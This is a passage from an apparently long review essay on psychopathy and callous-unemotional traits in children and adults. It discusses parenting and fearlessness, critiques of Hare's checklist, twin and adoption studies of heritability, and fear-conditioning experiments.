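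Like callous children, autistic children tend to look less at people's eyes, yet the autistic boys that Herpers and colleagues describe had intact affective empathy. So a lack of eye contact probably isn't enough to make a child callous. The Sydney experiment tested only whether boys could name an expression, and a boy who learns to recognize fear may still not care that someone is afraid.

### Whether the second route leads to the same values

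A defender of the missing-response view can say that a child who doesn't fit her upbringing simply has an inborn difference, and there is good reason to accept this. *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), a study of adopted children, found that inherited fearlessness and low affiliation both contributed to callous behavior, though positive parenting by the adoptive mother could offset the risk from fearlessness.

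But an inborn difference can block one way of learning something without making it impossible to learn. A child born deaf will not pick up speech by listening, but she can become fluent in a sign language if people around her use one. Her silence does not show that she lacks the capacity for language. Fearlessness might likewise block the usual way of learning moral values while leaving another way open. If so, both sides are right about the cause, and they disagree about what the child could have become.

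Low affiliation is harder for the fit view to explain, because it affects the route that is supposed to replace fear. The 200-family study scored the relationship partly by how responsive the child was to the parent and how much pleasure they shared. A high score may therefore mean that the child was already affectionate, and fearless but affectionate children may do well with almost any parents. Kochanska's 1997 result is less exposed to this problem, since it included the mother's own responsiveness. Children also affect how their parents treat them. *Fearlessness as an Underlying Mechanism Leading to Conduct Problems* suggests that fearless children tend to receive less warmth, and a twin study by Di Dio, Shewark and colleagues (2026), *Less Positive Parenting Appears to be a Consequence, Rather Than a Cause*, suggests that antisocial behavior in young people reduces positive parenting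 rather than the reverse.

Some children who already have CU traits seem to benefit from a good relationship with a parent. Hyde, Trentacosta and Bezek's *Annual Research Review* (2025) describes a study by Kochanska and colleagues in which a mutually responsive relationship with the mother, or shared good feeling with the father, predicted fewer later conduct problems in young children with high CU traits. Neither predicted fewer problems in children with lower CU traits. This is hard to explain if children with high CU traits are indifferent to affection. However, the outcome was conduct problems, and a child can behave better without becoming less callous.

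Much of Kochanska's evidence has the same gap. In her work with Aksan, a responsive relationship predicted more guilt in children generally, but the finding that fearless children especially depend on such a relationship was about their conduct. Kochanska and Aksan also found that guilt and conduct were only moderately related. A fearless boy who leaves the forbidden toys alone may do so because he is fond of his mother and has made her rules his own. This is more than obedience, and it extends beyond her. In the 200-family study, fearless children with good relationships also cheated less at a stranger's game. But the boy could keep all of these rules and still not care when another child cries.

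Kochanska's view implies that a warm upbringing can give a fearless child the concern for others that most children have. But if the child lacks an inborn response to others' distress, the same upbringing might produce someone who is loyal to a few people and follows their rules but is unmoved by a stranger's pain. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to observe how fearless children from warm homes respond when a stranger is hurt and no rule covers the situation.

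## The view that psychopathy is not a single condition

Researchers could test the explanations of Lykken, Blair and Kochanska most easily if psychopathy were a single condition. Psychopathic people would then provide a natural experiment, because they would be people of ordinary intelligence, often from ordinary homes, who lacked one thing that most people have. But if the label covers several different conditions, a study that compares psychopathic people with everyone else averages the results across those conditions.

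Jalava, Griffiths and Maraun (2015), in *The Myth of the Born Criminal*, argue that psychopathy is not a biologically based condition and trace the idea to an eighteenth-century theory that some people are born criminals. Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science at the University of Toronto who has worked with Jalava and Griffiths, doubts that psychopathy exists. Larsen (2025), in *Psychopathy Unmasked*, reviewed research from 1980 to 2024 on five common claims: that psychopathic people are unusually dangerous, that they are untreatable, that they lack empathy or moral understanding, that their brains are abnormal, and that scientists have a good theory of why. Larsen concludes that the evidence either fails to support these claims or refutes them, and says that nobody has ever documented a clear case of someone who fits the whole description.

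### Selecting people and measuring something

Larsen told a University of Chicago podcast that Hare's checklist, the PCL-R, selects people but doesn't measure anything. A checklist that gave points for being left-handed, owning a dog and disliking cheese would also select people quite consistently, but they wouldn't share a condition. To show that high scorers on the PCL-R do share one, researchers must find that they differ from other people in some way that the checklist didn't already use to select them. Larsen says that studies of empathy, moral psychology, emotion and impulse control have found no such difference. Brain scans have provided little more evidence of one. Larsen's *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* reports that 64 percent of 791 structural findings were null.

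Larsen also thinks that modern readers of Cleckley's case histories would see veterans traumatized by war, addicts, and women who were lesbian or divorced in a place that disapproved of both. This may fit some patients, such as Max, the boxer, who was a veteran, but it seems a poorer fit for the young woman who had stolen and lied since early childhood. Diagnosing either psychopathy or trauma from old case notes is risky.

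The argument about selection is sound, but the null results don't show that there is nothing to find. Many of the studies compare high-scoring prisoners with lower-scoring ones. If prisoners in general care less about others than the rest of the population does, these studies will understate how unusual the high scorers are. We would also expect null results if different high scorers had different problems, because each would show up only weakly in the average.

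### How two people can reach the same score

Eighteen of the checklist's items are divided among its four facets, and the other two, on promiscuity and short marriages, belong to none. Both of the invented prisoners in this table reach the usual cut-off score of 30.

| Part of the checklist | Items | Maximum score | Prisoner A | Prisoner B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
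| Affective | 4 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Lifestyle | 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Antisocial | 5 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Promiscuity and short marriages | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

One prisoner might be a cold, charming liar with a fairly short record, while another is reckless and often in trouble but shows nearly normal remorse and empathy. Someone could score 0 on all four affective items, the ones closest to callous-unemotional traits, and still reach a total of 32.

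About 8.5 million different sets of item scores add up to exactly 30, but that alone does little to show that psychopathy is several conditions. There are 15,504 ways to get exactly 15 questions right on a 20-question arithmetic test, and that doesn't mean there are 15,504 kinds of arithmetical ability. Different combinations of item scores matter only if the items measure different things. Prisoners A and B do seem to differ in kind, because only prisoner A is a good example of someone who knows what others feel and doesn't care.

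### Crime as part of the measure

The antisocial facet covers poor control of behavior, early behavior problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking the conditions of release and committing many types of crime. These items can supply a quarter of the total score. If a psychologist then says that a man commits crimes because he is a psychopath, the explanation is partly circular, because his past crimes are part of the evidence that he is a psychopath.

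Cooke, Michie and Skeem (2007), in *Understanding the structure of the Psychopathy Checklist*, propose avoiding this circularity by keeping only 13 of the checklist's 20 items. These cover an arrogant and deceitful manner, deficient emotion, and an impulsive and irresponsible lifestyle. Researchers can then treat crime as a possible consequence of psychopathy and test whether it follows. Skeem and Cooke (2010), in *Is Criminal Behavior a Central Component of Psychopathy?*, add that the field has confused the checklist with what it is supposed to measure. Jarrett (2010), in *What’s this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*, relays reports that libel threats from Robert Hare's lawyers delayed Skeem and Cooke's article for years.

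Hare and his colleague Craig Neumann reply that antisocial behavior indicates important psychopathic traits, and that the checklist predicts violence less well without it. The first point is reasonable, since breaking rules in many settings since childhood is some evidence of a person's traits. The second doesn't settle the matter because, as Cooke and colleagues point out, adding a person's age, sex or history of drug use would also improve the predictions, even though being male is not a symptom of psychopathy.

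Dropping the antisocial items wouldn't remove all of the circularity. Raters read a prisoner's file before they judge whether he is callous or lacks remorse, and a brutal crime probably affects both judgements. Measures of CU traits in children have less of this problem because their items are mostly about feelings and concern. Many children also score high on them without having conduct disorder, which would be hard to explain if the scales measured only bad behavior.

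### Whether raters agree

Researchers measure agreement between raters with a coefficient that is 1 when differences in scores come entirely from the people being scored and 0 when they come entirely from the raters and chance. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of the checklist in a Mexican prison, cites a coefficient of 0.87 in research settings but a range from 0.45 to 0.92 in ordinary practice. If scores in a prison have a standard deviation of 8 points, the typical error in one rating is about 3 points at a coefficient of 0.87 and about 6 at 0.45. With an error of 6 points, a man whose true score is 25 could easily get a 30.

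Some of the scoring error depends on which side hires the expert. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers led 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to believe that they were working for either the prosecution or the defense, then had them score the same offenders from the same files. The experts used the PCL-R and one other instrument, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of this size means that a prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a defense expert about 73 percent of the time.

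This is a strong reason to distrust scores from trials, but a weaker reason to distrust scores from research, where raters don't work for either side and usually agree well. Raters can still agree and be wrong, for example if they all assume that a charming prisoner must be insincere.

Studies of children have different problems, because they use short scales that are often filled in by parents or teachers without clinical training. A mother can see whether her son comforts his sister, but she has to guess whether he feels sorry for her. She may guess unkindly if his behavior has worn her out, and a teacher who knows him only in class may guess differently. Such errors could help explain why the mothers' ratings in Lynam's Pittsburgh study correlated only modestly with interviewers' ratings eleven years later.

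### Whether the traits belong together

Defenders of the concept say that the traits tend to occur together. Cooke and colleagues criticize the checklist but agree on this point, and they think psychopathy is a coherent disorder. They report that their three groups of traits are highly correlated and that other researchers have found the same structure.

However, traits can cluster without a common cause. Cooke and colleagues distinguish a single disorder that produces all the symptoms from a "hodge-podge" of problems that merely occur together. They accuse Hare's side of blurring this distinction by preferring a model in which four groups of traits are correlated with each other. Neumann and his colleagues answer that the correlations are strong enough to indicate an underlying disorder.

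Correlations between groups of psychopathic traits are weak evidence for or against a single disorder. Suppose that the interpersonal and emotional traits correlate at 0.6, the interpersonal and lifestyle traits at 0.5, and the emotional and lifestyle traits at 0.4. A single disorder would produce these figures if it correlated with the three groups at about 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58, because multiplying any two of these numbers gives the correlation between the corresponding groups. But a suitable set of three numbers exists for almost any three positive correlations, so the fit of a three-group model is no evidence of a single disorder. With four groups, there are six correlations to explain and only four numbers to adjust, so a single-disorder model can fail. Even if it fit, the cause could be the raters, since someone who has decided that a prisoner is manipulative may also be quicker to rate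 him as lacking remorse.

Defenders also say that CU traits help predict which children will behave badly later, even among children whose conduct is equally bad at the start. For adults, researchers disagree about how much the checklist predicts. Graupman, Miller and Kosson (2025), in *Comparing Psychopathy Subgroups Based on Restricted and Unrestricted Offender Samples*, call psychopathy one of the most reliable predictors of violent crime and reoffending. According to Larsen, if high-scoring and low-scoring offenders were called back after five years and everyone who had committed another crime wore a red shirt, nobody could tell by eye which group had more red shirts.

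Both could be right, because a link can be reliable and still be too small to see this way. But Hare and Neumann point out that the checklist predicts violence less well without the antisocial items. This suggests that much of its success comes from counting past misconduct, which predicts future misconduct whatever its cause. The dispute matters most in American death penalty cases. In *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised*, DeMatteo, Hart, Heilbrun and colleagues (2020) concluded that the checklist can't predict with any reasonable precision who will commit serious violence in prison. *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*, a commentary on their work, called this conclusion debatable and asked for more research in real-life settings.

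### Dimensions and subtypes

Many who defend psychopathy as a single condition no longer claim that psychopaths are a separate category of people. PCL-R ratings of 4,865 offenders showed no natural boundary between psychopaths and others, in either the total scores or the scores for its parts. The objection that the cut-off of 30 is arbitrary therefore fails, because defenders can accept that it is arbitrary and keep their view. Doctors also have to choose a threshold for high blood pressure, even though the condition does damage arteries.

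In the 1940s the American psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman argued that primary and secondary psychopaths behaved alike but for different reasons, and that only the primary ones were incapable of love and guilt. Researchers now use these terms for two variants of callous-unemotional traits. The primary variant goes with low anxiety and is thought to be more inherited, while the secondary variant goes with high anxiety and is thought to result more from adversity. Only the primary variant raises the question of why some people fail to acquire moral values despite an ordinary upbringing, and a study that mixes the two will include people whose upbringing was far from ordinary.

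Researchers have had trouble finding stable subtypes. Graupman and colleagues analyzed the scores of 1,438 men in an American county jail and found four groups. When they analyzed only the 574 men who scored 27 or more, they found three. Earlier studies of high scorers had found between two and four. Studies that also measured anxiety or other psychological problems commonly found a group resembling secondary psychopaths, but those that used only checklist scores often didn't.

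Graupman and colleagues think that two of the groups, one manipulative and the other explosive, represent the most prominent kinds of offender with psychopathic traits. They found that the explosive group may be easier to identify among high scorers. The cut-off could partly explain this. A man who isn't manipulative can reach 27 only by scoring high on most other things, so a sample of high scorers will contain sharper contrasts than the jail as a whole. The groups also differed in criminal history and psychological problems, but so would groups made by dividing a continuous range of scores. High scorers clearly vary a great deal, but this evidence doesn't establish how many conditions they have.

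### What depends on a distinct kind of person

Much of the research on upbringing doesn't depend on psychopathy being a distinct category. Kochanska studied how conduct varied with fearfulness and family relationships across the ordinary range, so she never had to sort children into psychopaths and others. Researchers can likewise use twin studies to estimate how far differences in CU traits are inherited without deciding who counts as a psychopath. Byrnes's comparison with a dial fits the dimensional view well, since a child's reaction to someone crying could be of any strength.

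Theories about what psychopaths as a group lack are more vulnerable to the possibility that psychopathy is several conditions. Suppose that half the people in a psychopathic sample are poor at learning fear but react normally to other people's distress, and the other half learn fear normally but react weakly to distress. If each half is one standard deviation below average on its weaker measure, the whole sample will be half a standard deviation below average on both. A researcher looking only at the averages might conclude that psychopaths have two mild impairments and propose a single cause for them. Blair may have been right to widen his theory beyond reactions to distress, but group averages can't show that. If the two weaknesses have one cause, people who have more of one should tend to have more of the other.

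A single person who fully understood other people's suffering and was completely unmoved by it would show that such a mind is possible, even if no two psychopaths were alike. Philosophers who cite psychopaths as examples sometimes overlook that a high checklist score doesn't identify such a person. Most high scorers may just be moved less than average, and some, like prisoner B, may be moved nearly as much as anyone. Researchers who want to learn what happens when a child's reaction to distress is weak would do better to measure that reaction directly and choose children by the result than to rely on a checklist total.

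## How far the traits are inherited and how ordinary the upbringing was

Jack, one of Cleckley's patients, had successful brothers and sisters. Their success makes it harder to blame the home they all grew up in, but it doesn't show that Jack inherited his character, because siblings differ in their genes and their parents may also treat them differently. Twins make a better comparison because twins of both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, but identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins are only as similar genetically as other siblings.

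### The twin method

*The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ratings of CU traits in 13,486 seven-year-old twins, mostly made by their mothers. The twins were from the Twins Early Development Study, which follows twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996 and has supplied much of the evidence on CU traits. Scores correlated at 0.65 for identical twins and 0.37 for fraternal twins.

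If only the home made twins alike, these figures should be about the same. Fraternal twins are on average half as similar genetically as identical twins, so the gap between the correlations reflects half of the influence of genes. Doubling it gives the heritability:

2 × (0.65 − 0.37) = 0.56

Genes therefore account for 0.56 of the 0.65 correlation between identical twins, and the shared environment for the other 0.09. The correlation falls 0.35 short of 1, and the nonshared environment, which includes measurement error, accounts for that gap. Tomlinson and her co-authors also fitted a full statistical model, which gave 0.59 for genes, 0.07 for the shared environment and 0.34 for the nonshared environment.

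They did the same with 1,196 American twins aged 6 to 11 from poorer neighborhoods. The correlations were 0.46 for identical twins and 0.20 for fraternal twins, which give a slightly negative estimate for the shared environment. The best model set that estimate to zero and attributed 51% of the variation to genes and 49% to the nonshared environment.

A heritability of 0.59 means that genetic differences account for 59 percent of the variation in a trait among the children in one population. It doesn't mean that 59 percent of a callous girl's coldness came from her genes. The figure would rise if every family began raising children in the same way, because the children's environments would then differ less. The twin method assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the method overstates the role of genes.

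### Callous children with and without conduct problems

In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding, a psychologist at University College London, and her colleagues looked at the most callous children in the same British study. From teachers' ratings of 3,687 twin pairs, they picked out the children who scored at least 1.3 standard deviations above average, roughly the top tenth. They then measured how much closer to the average these children's twins scored. If genes matter, these children's fraternal twins should score closer to the average than their identical twins.

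*Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* (Tuvblad, Fanti and colleagues, 2016) lists a heritability of 0.67 for high CU traits. For antisocial behavior, it lists 0.81 among children who also had high CU traits and 0.30 among those who didn't. The margins of error are wide. The 0.81 could be as low as 0.50, and the 0.30 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.70, so the difference is less certain than it looks. *Heritability of antisocial behaviour at 9* (Viding, Jones and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison with 1,865 same-sex twin pairs. The heritability of antisocial behavior was 0.75 with high CU traits and 0.53 without them, a smaller difference, and the margins of error again overlapped.

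The results pointed in the same direction both times, which suggests that two boys who hit other children equally often may do so for different reasons. In the 2005 study, the shared environment accounted for an estimated 34% of antisocial behavior without CU traits but only 5% with them. Tuvblad and her co-authors also list a study in which CU traits were at least as heritable in children who behaved well (80%) as in antisocial children (68%). The traits' heritability therefore can't come simply from counting bad behavior as a sign of coldness.

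### Age, error and the person doing the rating

Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, used mothers' ratings of 8,958 twin pairs from the British study at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. They separated each child's baseline, or general level of the traits, from the tendency to become more or less callous with age. Genes accounted for 76.5 percent of the differences in baseline but only 43.6 percent of the differences in change, with the nonshared environment accounting for another 43.2 percent of the latter. The genes that affected change were almost entirely different from those that affected the baseline. A child's score at 7 only weakly predicted the score at 16 (correlation 0.31).

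The baseline looks more heritable than a score from any one age because it contains less error. The British questionnaire had only seven items on CU traits. Judging by reliability figures from Takahashi and colleagues and Tomlinson and colleagues, random error may make up between a quarter and a little over a third of the variation in scores at age 7. The nonshared environment accounted for only about a third of the variation at that age, so most of that third could be error. Some of it is probably real environmental influence, since the nonshared environment still accounted for 21.7 percent of the differences in baseline.

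Estimates of the shared environment vary much more, as this table of rounded figures illustrates.

| Study | Age | Main rater | Genes | Shared environment | Nonshared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvblad and colleagues, Sweden | 5 | Teacher | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, Britain | 7 | Mother | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, United States | 6–11 | Mother | 0.51 | 0 | 0.49 |
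| Takahashi and colleagues, Britain | 9 | Mother | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Takahashi and colleagues, Britain | 16 | Mother | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Takahashi and colleagues, Britain | Baseline over all four ages | Mother | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The short questionnaire doesn't explain the larger shared effects in adolescence. In *Genetic and environmental aetiology of the dimensions of Callous-Unemotional traits*, Henry, Pingault and colleagues (2015) used the much longer Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits with 5,092 of the same pairs at 16 and estimated the shared effect at 0.26. But the shared environment did not contribute significantly to either the baseline or the change with age. The influences that made twins alike at 9 had mostly stopped doing so by 16, and others had replaced them.

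Some of the apparent effect of the shared environment may come from rater bias. In the Swedish study of 1,189 five-year-olds, the same teacher rated both twins in 85 percent of pairs, and a teacher who judges children harshly will give both twins high scores. If the true heritability were 0.6, the shared environment had no effect, and a fifth of the variation in ratings came from how harshly people rate, the twin method would give a heritability of 0.48 and a shared environment effect of 0.20. Bias of this size could explain much of the shared environment effect at ages 9 and 16. The Swedish shared environment estimate of 0.48 would require a far larger bias, though, and it is unclear why the British mothers' harshness would have affected the results at 9 but not at 7.

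Parents and teachers in the British study also disagreed about children's CU traits. Their ratings correlated at only 0.23 at age 7, so a heritability of 0.6 for mothers' ratings reflects what mothers notice at home.

None of these studies identifies a gene. The 2005 study recommended that geneticists looking for the causes of antisocial behavior focus on CU traits because they are so heritable. But Takahashi and his co-authors warn that a genome-wide search, which compares many people's DNA to find variants associated with a trait, may miss the relevant ones. If different genes matter at different ages, a search that pools young children with adolescents will dilute both sets of effects. They speculate that the genes that influence the baseline affect how strongly a child reacts emotionally or how much she enjoys company, and that the genes that influence later change affect planning and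 sensitivity to what others think. Their suggestion about the baseline would fit almost every theory of what callous children lack, including Lykken's and Blair's.

### What a small shared environment leaves open

The shared environment includes only the influences that make twins alike, so a small estimate for it doesn't mean that parents have little influence. If a mother is warmer to one twin than to the other, the effect counts as nonshared environment, and if she loses patience with identical twins because both inherited the same temper, it counts as genetic.

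The twin method can also miss an effect of upbringing that is limited to certain children. In a hypothetical population, one child in ten is born fearless, fearlessness is fully inherited, and half of all homes are warm enough to prevent a fearless child from becoming callous. Other children turn out well in any home, so one child in twenty becomes callous. Identical twins always match, and fraternal twins correlate at about 0.53. The usual calculation therefore gives a heritability of 0.95 and a shared environment of 0.05, even though no child would become callous if every fearless child grew up in a warm home.

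High heritability is therefore compatible with Kochanska's view that fearless children especially depend on warmth. It fits less well with Abe's idea that ambitious, distant parents produced Cleckley's patients. If such parents had a large effect on all their children, siblings would resemble each other more than their genes could explain, but there is little such extra resemblance in CU traits at age 7.

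Adoption studies can test for an interaction like the one in the example because the people who pass on their genes do not raise the child. *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits* cites a 2016 study by Luke Hyde and colleagues as evidence that responsive parenting can offset genetic risk. Hyde's team followed 561 American children who were adopted, usually within days of birth. They asked the biological mothers about serious antisocial behavior in their own past. They also filmed some of the adoptive mothers tidying up toys with the child for three minutes when the child was 18 months old, and counted remarks such as "good job."

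Adopted children whose biological mothers had been more antisocial showed more callous behavior at 27 months. The link was modest (standardized coefficient 0.16), and the biological mother's history predicted neither defiance nor attention problems. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more showed less callous behavior (−0.19), even after the researchers allowed for how callous the child had been at 18 months. The biological mother's history predicted callous behavior when the adoptive mother gave little praise (0.24), but hardly at all when she gave a lot (0.01).

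Because the children were adopted, the link between praise and callousness can't come from genes passed on by the mothers who raised them, which is a great advantage over studies of ordinary families. But the children were barely two, and callous behavior at that age may not last. Some of the risk that appears inherited could also come from the prenatal environment, although the researchers controlled for complications around birth. Praise may have protected the children, but the adoptive families were unusually well off and few of their homes were bad.

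The earlier finding that inherited fearlessness and low affiliation contribute to callous behavior came from the same families. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* adds that the child's own fearlessness at 18 months helped explain the link between inherited fearlessness and callous behavior, but the child's own affiliation at that age didn't explain the link between inherited low affiliation and callous behavior.

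Crime is a much broader outcome than these traits, and both the biological and the adoptive family influence it. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* reports a study of 18,070 adoptees in which criminal behavior by biological parents and siblings raised the odds of a conviction about 1.5 times, and criminal behavior in the adoptive family raised them 1.3 to 1.4 times. The researchers found no interaction between the biological and adoptive family influences.

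### When parents treat identical twins differently

If one identical twin is more callous than the other, their genes can't explain the difference, so researchers can ask whether the parents treated the two differently.

Takahashi and colleagues compare two such studies, which came to different conclusions. Viding and three colleagues studied 2,254 pairs of identical twins from the British study. Parents reported how often they smacked, shouted at, ignored or punished each twin at 7, and parents and teachers rated each twin's CU traits at 7 and 12. At 7, the twin who got more of this treatment tended to be more callous. But once the researchers allowed for how callous each twin already was at 7, differences in discipline predicted essentially no difference in CU traits at 12 (coefficients of 0.02 for parents' ratings and 0.03 for teachers'), though they did predict a small difference in conduct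 problems.

The other study, by Rebecca Waller and colleagues in 2018, found that parenting mattered. It sampled 227 pairs of identical twins aged 6 to 11, according to the University of Michigan's *Antisocial behaviors in children linked to parenting*. Parents rated their own harshness and warmth towards each twin, and mothers rated the twins' behavior. *Annual Research Review* reports that the twin who got harsher treatment was more aggressive and more callous, while the twin who got less warmth was more callous but not more aggressive.

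Waller measured everything at one time, so a mother may have been less warm to one twin because he was already more callous. The British study handled this better, so its finding on harshness is more convincing. But it didn't measure warmth, the part of parenting that seemed to matter specifically for CU traits in Waller's study. Neither study can detect the effect of anything parents did equally to both twins. A mother who was equally cold to both would have no effect on the difference between them.

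### What children do to their parents

Callous children may make their parents less warm. *The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits* describes a five-year study of adolescent boys who had been arrested. When a boy's CU traits rose, his parents' warmth later fell, but greater warmth didn't lead to a later fall in his CU traits. The study compared each boy with himself over time, so stable differences between families can't explain the result. But these parents may already have tried warmth for years, and the result is only weak evidence about whether warmth would have helped when the boys were two.

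The earlier finding by Di Dio and colleagues that antisocial behavior in young people reduces positive parenting is consistent with this. If this is common, someone who meets a callous 14-year-old boy and his distant mother could easily mistake her distance for a cause of his behavior rather than an effect. His upbringing may have been quite ordinary until his behavior exhausted her.

The evidence is weaker for harsh parenting in middle childhood. In *Reciprocal Effects Between Negative Parenting and Children's Callous-Unemotional Traits* (2024), Patrizia Pezzoli and colleagues followed 9,260 twin pairs from the British study between the ages of 7 and 12 to see whether negative parenting led to CU traits or the reverse. They asked parents about harsh discipline, such as hitting and shouting, and about negative feelings towards the child (Psychiatric News, 2024). Negative parenting and CU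 traits were only modestly linked, and there were only weak signs that the traits affected later parenting. At the younger ages, genes explained most of the differences in how negatively parents treated their children. Parents treated identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, so something the children had inherited was probably affecting their parents, even if it wasn't mainly callousness.

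*The Influence of Parenting on Callous-Unemotional Traits*, the editorial that accompanied this study, argues that measuring warmth might have given different results. It points out that in the study of arrested adolescents, a lack of warmth was linked specifically to CU traits, while hostility was linked specifically to antisocial behavior. The objection is fair and applies equally to the British study of identical twins. Much of the best genetic evidence that parenting hardly affects CU traits concerns shouting and smacking rather than warmth.

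Parents and children may also both be cold because of genes they share. Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, studied 550 adolescent twins and their parents. Parents with more of the interpersonal and emotional features of psychopathy were harsher and less warm, and their children had more CU traits. Some callous children therefore have both an inherited risk and a parent poorly suited to offsetting it.

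### Parenting from infancy to adolescence

Paz, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Using machine learning to identify parenting features prospectively related to callous-unemotional traits*, studied children from the same poor rural areas where Broussard and colleagues had tested temperament. They used 74 measures of parenting from when the children were between 6 months and seven and a half years old, and parents' ratings of the children's CU traits at ages 12 to 14. They trained and tested their model on 792 children in the same way as Broussard and colleagues.

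Parenting explained 8.2 percent of the variation in CU traits and 4.5 percent of the variation in conduct problems. Ten of the fourteen most useful predictors of CU traits concerned the parent's emotional sensitivity, and nine were measured in the child's first three years. One was how detached the parent seemed while playing with a six-month-old. Each measure had only a small correlation with the traits, between 0.09 and 0.22 for nearly all of the top fourteen.

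Temperament had explained only 2 percent in Broussard's study, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because Broussard predicted the traits at 7. An effect of 8.2 percent over several years is respectable, and researchers rated most of the important predictors from video rather than relying on mothers' opinions of their own parenting. But Paz and her co-authors acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effects of parenting from those of shared genes or the child's influence on the parent. The early measures are more persuasive because a six-month-old has had less time than a teenager to discourage her mother. Even so, some babies smile back less than others, and a detached mother may have passed on genes for detachment.

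### Callous children who are anxious

Averages over all callous children may hide the difference between the primary variant, with low anxiety, and the secondary variant, with high anxiety. In theory, children with the secondary variant had ordinary or even strong feelings at first and became callous in response to abuse or other adversity. Researchers call this a phenocopy, an environmentally caused copy of a condition that is usually genetic.

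An earlier test with the British twins gave the theory little support. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, Humayun and colleagues (2014) took seven-year-olds in the top tenth for CU traits and divided them by teachers' ratings of anxiety. Heritability was 0.75 in the 627 children with low anxiety and 0.66 in the 119 with high anxiety, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The shared environment had no detectable effect in either group.

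Tomlinson and her co-authors studied all the children in their two samples, not only the most callous, and tested whether genetic and environmental influences on CU traits changed as anxiety rose. In both samples, the nonshared environment mattered more for anxious children. In the British sample, genes also mattered less, at least in the simpler of two models. By that model's estimates, genes account for about 87 percent of the variation among the least anxious children, but about half among children halfway up the anxiety scale.

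The other model also allowed the influence of the shared environment to vary with anxiety, and in it genetic influence rose with anxiety. Taken literally, its estimates imply that the shared environment accounts for more than half of the variation among the least anxious children, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. This model fitted the British data slightly better, but Tomlinson and her co-authors distrust it because the shared environment has so little influence overall that estimates of how that influence changes are unstable. They may be right, but the claim that primary traits are more heritable depends on that judgement.

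The rise in the nonshared environment is better supported, since it appeared in both countries and both models. It didn't appear when the researchers looked at general misbehavior instead of CU traits, so it probably isn't just due to mothers rating anxious children erratically. Whether adversity is responsible is unclear, because the researchers didn't measure trauma. Also, a violent father who frightens both twins would count as part of the shared environment, unless he singles out one of them or they react differently.

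### Whose upbringing was ordinary

Many callous children seem to have had an ordinary upbringing, in the sense that their parents did roughly what most parents do. About five sixths of the highly callous seven-year-olds in Humayun's sample had low anxiety, and for these children, sharing a home had no detectable effect on how alike twins were. Low anxiety doesn't prove that a child was well treated, and a teacher may not notice that a child is anxious. But if bad homes were the main cause of callousness in children like these, twins raised together should be more alike than their genes can explain.

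"Ordinary upbringing" is a less accurate description for callous children who are also anxious, because researchers have linked this variant to abuse and other serious adversity. It is also a poor description when a parent has psychopathic traits. Both groups may well be more common in clinics and courts than among ordinary schoolchildren, so a study of young offenders is a poor way to find people who became callous despite an ordinary upbringing.

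Upbringing can also be less ordinary for one child than for another in the same home. Parents who start out equally warm to all their children may be much less warm to the callous one by the time he is 14.

Ordinary parenting can also fail to give a particular child what that child needs. The adoptive mothers who often praised their toddlers seem to have cancelled a risk that other capable, well-off mothers did not. If that result holds up in older children, most parents of callous children did nothing wrong by ordinary standards, but some of their children could have turned out differently with different parenting.

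## Learning from threat, punishment and distress, and the role of the amygdala

Lykken and Blair both expected psychopathic people to be poor at learning fear. Psychologists test this with fear conditioning, in which they present a neutral signal, such as a buzzer or an unfamiliar face, and follow it with a shock or another unpleasant event. After a few repetitions, most people sweat slightly at the signal alone, which electrodes on the skin can detect.

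### Knowing that pain is coming

In Lykken's 1957 experiment, a buzzer signalled an electric shock. The psychopathic participants, whom he identified by Cleckley's criteria, sweated less at the buzzer than the others did. *SPR Award, 1998*, the Society for Psychophysiological Research's citation for a prize Lykken received, credits Hare and others with replicating this result many times.

A weak bodily reaction could mean that these people hadn't worked out what the buzzer meant. Niels Birbaumer and his colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested this in *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy* (2005). They scanned the brains of ten psychopathic offenders on bail or parole and ten men of similar age and education from the community. The men looked at photographs of neutral faces, some of which were followed by painful pressure. The ordinary men began to sweat at these faces and to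 find them unpleasant, and their amygdalas and several connected areas became more active. The psychopathic men knew just as well which faces meant pain, but they didn't sweat at them or come to dislike them, and the same brain areas showed no significant activity.

These men correctly predicted the pain but were unmoved by the prospect, even though they would be the ones to feel it. Each group had only ten men, so the result needs support from other studies. The comparison men were also not offenders, so drug use or other factors common among offenders could have contributed to the difference.

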